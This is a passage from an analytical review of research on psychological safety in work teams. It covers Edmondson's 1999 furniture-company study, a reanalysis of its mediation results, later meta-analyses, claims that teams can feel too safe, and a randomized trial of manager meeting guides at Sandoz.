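That last study, of operating room nurses, describes psychological safety as a property of teams but treats each nurse's answer as an independent observation. Many other studies do the same. Montenegro‐Méndez and colleagues, for example, recruited nurses through professional associations, mailing lists and social media and analyzed their answers individually. Studies like these measure how safe each person thinks their team is, which is closer to Kahn's concept than to Edmondson's.

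The two kinds of analysis can give different answers. For example, two teams might have three members each. In the first, members rate their team's safety at 3, 4 and 5, and speak up once, twice and three times a month, respectively. In the second, they rate it at 5, 6 and 7, and speak up as often as their counterparts in the first. Across all six people, safety ratings and speaking up correlate at .63. But the second team speaks up no more than the first, although its average rating is two points higher. Perhaps confident people both feel safer and talk more. The correlation comes entirely from differences between teammates, so it is not evidence that a safer team would speak up more.

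Treating teammates as independent also makes results look more certain than they are, because people in the same team tend to give similar answers. With an intraclass correlation of .39 and about eight answers per team, Edmondson's 427 responses contain roughly as much information about the overall average as 110 independent ones. For this reason, she ran her main analyses on the 51 team averages.

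Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Enactment of Knowledge Sharing*, checked for agreement before averaging answers from 197 employees in 32 teams. On one index, which compares the spread of answers within a team to what random answering would produce, agreement was very high at .965. But the intraclass correlation was only .213, and the reliability of the team averages was .619, below the usual standard of .70. Teammates can agree closely because people in every team give similar answers, and then the averages do little to distinguish the teams. Qian and colleagues still used the averages, partly because they treated safety as a group-level concept in theory, although the check should help establish whether it is one.

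Abousoliman and Elgamal (2026), in *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up behavior*, surveyed 288 nurses in 13 Egyptian hospitals. They were more careful about what their data could support, writing that conclusions about teams would require evidence that individual answers can be combined. Nurses who felt safer did not report speaking up significantly more often. This counts somewhat against Edmondson's mechanism, which should also affect individuals' decisions about whether to speak, but it does not show whether nurses in safer teams speak up more.

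## Does psychological safety improve performance by helping teams learn?

Edmondson tested her theory in 1999 at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, which she called Office Design Incorporated. She predicted that team members would feel safer if they had coaching from their leader and context support, which is the information, resources, training and rewards that a team gets. Safer members would engage in more learning behavior, and teams that learned more would do better work for their customers. She also expected team efficacy, members' shared belief that they can do the job, to encourage learning.

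### A study of 51 teams

After initial observation and 17 interviews, Edmondson sent a survey to all 496 members of 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 teams replied. Thirty-four of these teams consisted of a manager or supervisor and the people who reported to them. The others managed themselves, developed products or ran temporary projects. Two or three outside managers who received each team's work rated its learning and performance. Another researcher, who had not seen the survey results, interviewed 31 other managers about how the company had set up the teams. Finally, Edmondson visited seven teams that had scored high or low on learning.

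The outside ratings matter because people who like their team may praise everything about it, so their answers about safety and learning could correlate even if neither affected the other. Safety explained 63 percent of the variance in members' ratings of learning, but only 35 percent in outsiders' ratings. The lower figure is more convincing because different people rated safety and learning. But the outsiders hardly distinguished learning from performance, as their ratings of the two correlated at .81, and Edmondson avoided analyses that relied on separating the two. Some managers may have seen that a team did good work and assumed that it had learned a lot.

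By Edmondson's count, the results supported six of her eight hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Main result | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Teams that learn more perform better | Learning explained 26% of the variance in outsiders' ratings of performance | Support |
| 2. Safer teams learn more | Safety explained 63% (members' ratings) and 35% (outsiders' ratings) | Support |
| 3. Safety affects performance through learning | Safety lost significance once learning was in the model | Support |
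| 4. Teams with more efficacy learn more | Efficacy explained 23% (members) and 26% (outsiders) | Support |
| 5. Efficacy still predicts learning after accounting for safety | No for members' ratings, yes for outsiders' | No support |
| 6. Coaching and context support go with safety | Context support p < .001, coaching p = .06 | Support |
| 7. Coaching and context support affect learning through safety | Both lost significance once safety was in the model | Support |
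| 8. Coaching and context support affect learning through efficacy | Coaching did not predict efficacy (p = .95) | No support |

Edmondson was generous to the sixth hypothesis, because coaching narrowly missed the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance when she analyzed the team averages. It was clearly significant when she analyzed the 427 individual answers instead. However, the same people had rated both their leader's coaching and their team's safety, so she called her findings on the causes of safety tentative.

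Edmondson wrote in the paper's abstract that efficacy is not associated with learning after controlling for safety, but this was true only of members' own ratings. In the outsiders' ratings, efficacy still had a significant effect alongside safety, and lost significance only when the model also included coaching and context support. She also measured efficacy with only three items, whose Cronbach's alpha was .63, well below that of the safety scale. A less reliable scale tends to show weaker relations, so efficacy may matter more for learning than she found.

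### The Stain Team and the Publications Team

The Stain Team, a self-managed team that stained furniture parts, was one of the high-learning teams. The plant often moved its members to other jobs, leaving two or three people to do the work of six. Margie, a long-time member, recalled that two years earlier, under a different leader and structure, people had blamed each other. When workers further down the line complained about drips, the team would look for something those workers had done wrong. Now the team thanked them and fixed the part. She said the team had come to believe that these workers wanted to help make a better product. When members were unsure about a part, they asked others in the stain area whether they saw a problem. They didn't say what worried them, so that they would get an honest second opinion.

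The Publications Team, which prepared brochures for dealers, was among the low-learning teams. One member said its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well", and another said people were "put down for being different". The leader divided the work herself and tried to keep the loads fair. Members sat near each other but mostly worked alone, and they complained that they got no honest feedback. Some were planning to leave.

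Two other publications teams had the same general task, so the work itself probably did not prevent learning. The Publications Team scored 3.9 on both safety and learning. One of the other teams scored 5.0 on safety and 4.2 on learning, and the other scored 5.9 and 5.4. The first team's lead in learning was small, though, considering how much safer its members felt.

The Publications Team's members also rated their context support much lower than the other two teams did (3.3 against 4.5 and 5.4). Yet outside managers rated the three teams' support about equally, at 3, 3.5 and 3.5 on a five-point scale. Members may have known about shortages that managers missed, or an unhappy team may have rated everything low, including its resources. If unhappy teams often do this, the survey exaggerates how much context support contributes to safety.

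Safety and learning went together in all seven teams that Edmondson visited, but she had chosen them for their extreme learning scores. Coaching was less consistently associated with learning. The leader of a help desk team described efforts to coach its members, but they still reported persistent conflict, while a product development team brainstormed energetically under a passive leader. Context support was adequate in all three low-learning teams and inadequate in two of the four high-learning ones. Edmondson concluded that teams that learn can overcome a poor setup, while teams that don't are likely to stay stuck unless somebody intervenes.

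### Testing the path through learning

Edmondson's third hypothesis was that learning mediated the effect of psychological safety on performance, meaning that safety improved performance by helping teams learn. For this to hold, learning had to predict performance, safety had to predict learning, and the effect of safety on performance had to shrink or vanish once learning was in the same model. She tested these conditions using members' ratings of learning and outsiders' ratings of performance.

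The results met all three conditions. When safety was the only predictor, teams that scored one point higher on it averaged .67 points higher in outsiders' ratings of performance. When learning was added to the model, the coefficient for safety fell to .25 and was no longer significant (p = .42), while the coefficient for learning was .60 and significant. The study therefore found no clear evidence that safer teams performed better than less safe teams with the same level of learning.

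That is weaker than evidence that safety has no other effect. Edmondson did not calculate how large a direct effect her data allowed, but her published correlations permit an estimate. Safety correlated .80 with learning and .47 with outsiders' ratings of performance, and learning correlated .52 with those ratings. In standardized units, the estimated effects on performance are:

- Safety, holding learning constant: (.47 − .80 × .52) / (1 − .80²) = .15
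- Learning, holding safety constant: (.52 − .80 × .47) / (1 − .80²) = .40

Multiplying the effect of learning by .80 gives an indirect effect of about .32 through learning, which leaves about .15 of the total .47 as the direct effect. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from roughly −.26 to .56, so the direct effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the indirect effect.

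The interval is so wide because safe teams were nearly always learning teams. Only 36 percent of the variance in safety was independent of learning, so the data separate their effects about as well as data from 18 teams would if safety and learning were unrelated. By the same calculation, the interval for the effect of learning runs from about zero to .81. Edmondson reported that effect as significant, and rounding in the published correlations may explain the difference, but the evidence that safety improves performance through learning is not strong either.

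Edmondson wrote that a survey at one point in time could not demonstrate causality, and a bigger sample would not solve that problem. Suppose that learning behavior improves performance and also makes people feel safer, because they see colleagues admit mistakes without being punished. Safety would then correlate with performance, and the correlation would disappear after controlling for learning, just as it would if safety led to learning, which then improved performance. Edmondson thought some feedback of this kind was likely. Success could also make a team more relaxed. She noted too that all the teams belonged to one company and that 51 teams was a small sample for analyses with several variables.

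### Evidence from other teams

Many researchers have since studied the same relations elsewhere. In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. ScienceForWork, summarizing their meta-analysis, describes a strong link between safety and learning behaviors. Following Kahn, Frazier and colleagues also argued that people who are less afraid of the consequences put more energy into their work, which could improve performance even if nobody learns anything new.

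Sanner and Bunderson (2015), in *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, analyzed 51 studies of 3,687 teams. The average corrected correlations were .58 between safety and learning, .39 between learning and performance, and .32 between safety and performance. Applying the same calculation as above to these averages splits the .32 into about .18 through learning and .14 direct. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies, and only 11 studies measured both learning and performance. Still, it suggests that learning accounts for a little over half of the relation between safety and performance, a smaller share than in Edmondson's data.

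Sanner and Bunderson mainly wanted to know when safety matters. They looked up each team's occupation in databases that rate how complex the work is, how much creativity it requires and how much people must make sense of unclear situations. In occupations above the median on these characteristics, safety correlated .64 to .66 with learning and .36 to .40 with performance. Below the median, the correlations were .34 to .39 with learning and .15 to .27 with performance. This fits Edmondson's expectation that teams doing routine work have less to gain from learning, although safer teams tended to learn more even in routine work.

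Of the 27 field studies of safety and learning, 81 percent involved more demanding work, in occupations above the median on creativity, so the average of .58 probably overstates the relation for work in general. But the comparison is between studies, and demanding jobs may differ from routine ones in other ways, such as attracting people who are keener to learn.

### Can a team feel too safe?

Some researchers have argued that high psychological safety can make performance worse. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, reported that moderate levels were associated with better performance on assigned tasks, but high levels with declining performance. They proposed that people who feel very safe get distracted from routine work, and that holding a team collectively accountable can counteract this. Their five studies covered employees of knowledge-based companies,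 hospital nurses, staff in biomedical start-ups, 82 work units and a retail chain. Cappelli gave the example, in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, of a nurse giving medicine, who should follow the protocol exactly and not try something different.

The example mixes up two things. A nurse can follow every protocol and still need to feel safe enough to report a wrong dose.

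Psych Safety, a site that promotes the concept and so is not neutral, raises more serious statistical objections to the paper. In the three studies that give a percentile, the estimated decline begins only at the 97th percentile of safety or higher, where there are few observations. Eldor and colleagues reported no test of whether the decline was larger than chance would produce.

They also fitted models with a squared term for safety. This term should be negative if performance rises and then falls as safety increases, but it was positive for six of the seven outcomes. None of the studies measured distraction, and Eldor and colleagues assumed the work was routine without measuring how routine it was.

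The retail study is the strongest of the five because it measured outcomes using mystery shoppers and sales figures. In stores with little accountability, greater psychological safety was associated with worse service and lower productivity. Psych Safety concludes that the paper doesn't establish that high safety harms performance but doesn't rule it out either, which seems right.

Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) raise a similar concern in *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* They followed 545 New York City public schools over three annual surveys, with more than 170,000 teacher responses. Schools where teachers felt safer were less likely to meet their federal performance target, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to meet it. The best results over time came with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability. According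 to Psych Safety's summary of the study, the result surprised the researchers, who suggested that without accountability a school may become a "complaining zone" where people speak freely about things that don't improve the work.

This claim is harder to dismiss than the one about routine tasks because the researchers followed the schools over time and used an outside measure of performance. But even teachers in the "low" group did not feel very unsafe, so the study cannot show what happens when people are afraid. It also measured safety across whole schools, not in small teams.

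### Can managers make a team safer?

The best causal evidence comes from a randomized trial at Sandoz, then the generic drugs division of Novartis. Fernández Castro ran it with Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe in the fall of 2021 and describes it in *Managing Culture* (2025). The trial included 544 teams with 4,349 employees. Managers in two groups got a one-page guide and emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings with each team member. One group was told to discuss the person's needs and aspirations, and the other to remove obstacles to the person's work. Managers in a control group were told only that a study of meetings was under way.

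After about six weeks, teams whose managers had the guide on needs scored 1.7 points higher on safety than the control group, on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, at 14 percent of a standard deviation, but the intervention was only a few emails, and managers were free to ignore the advice. The guide on obstacles raised safety by 0.8 points, which could be chance. The guide on needs helped teams that had started in the lowest third most, raising their safety by 4.9 points, while the guide on obstacles helped those in the middle third, by 2.9 points. Fernández Castro calls these comparisons exploratory.

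The trial supports the part of Edmondson's model that narrowly missed statistical significance in 1999, by showing that a leader's actions can change how safe a team feels. It measured safety with two of the company's own questions, about sharing feedback and valuing different perspectives, instead of her scale. Employees did not become more comfortable speaking their minds in the company as a whole, which fits her view that such beliefs form in the immediate team.

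The trial provides much less evidence about learning. Teams in the needs group agreed more strongly, by 1.8 points, that the company encouraged them to find new and better ways of working. They also agreed slightly more that it encouraged informed risks. Fernández Castro's text describes both increases as significant, but the second was not. People can also feel encouraged to experiment without doing so. The guide led to more frequent meetings and better opinions of the manager, either of which could have made people feel encouraged without any change in psychological safety.

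The trial also did not measure how well teams performed. The abstract of Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025), *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, links safe cultures to team performance, but the dissertation's evidence consists of survey answers about innovation and records of who changed teams. The trial therefore did not experimentally test the later steps of Edmondson's model, from safety to learning and from learning to performance.

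### How safety changes over time

*Paradise Lost (and Restored?)* (Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2025) followed more than 10,000 healthcare workers and found that people in their first year felt safer than their longer-serving colleagues, but then lost that advantage. The data came from the United States between 2017 and 2021, according to the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources. Bransby and colleagues suggest that others excuse a newcomer's questions for a while and later expect the same person to know the answers. Edmondson's original theory might lead one to expect people to feel safer the longer they stay, because she thought that members' beliefs would converge as they went through the same events and that each unpunished risk would make the next one easier.

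Newcomers lost less of their sense of safety in departments where people generally felt safe. But the longer people stayed, the more their sense of safety depended on individual differences and the less on the group's climate. This fits poorly with the idea that shared experience gradually produces a shared belief. In the furniture company, Edmondson had found no significant effect of team tenure on safety after accounting for coaching and context support, but a single survey could not show how anyone's view had changed.
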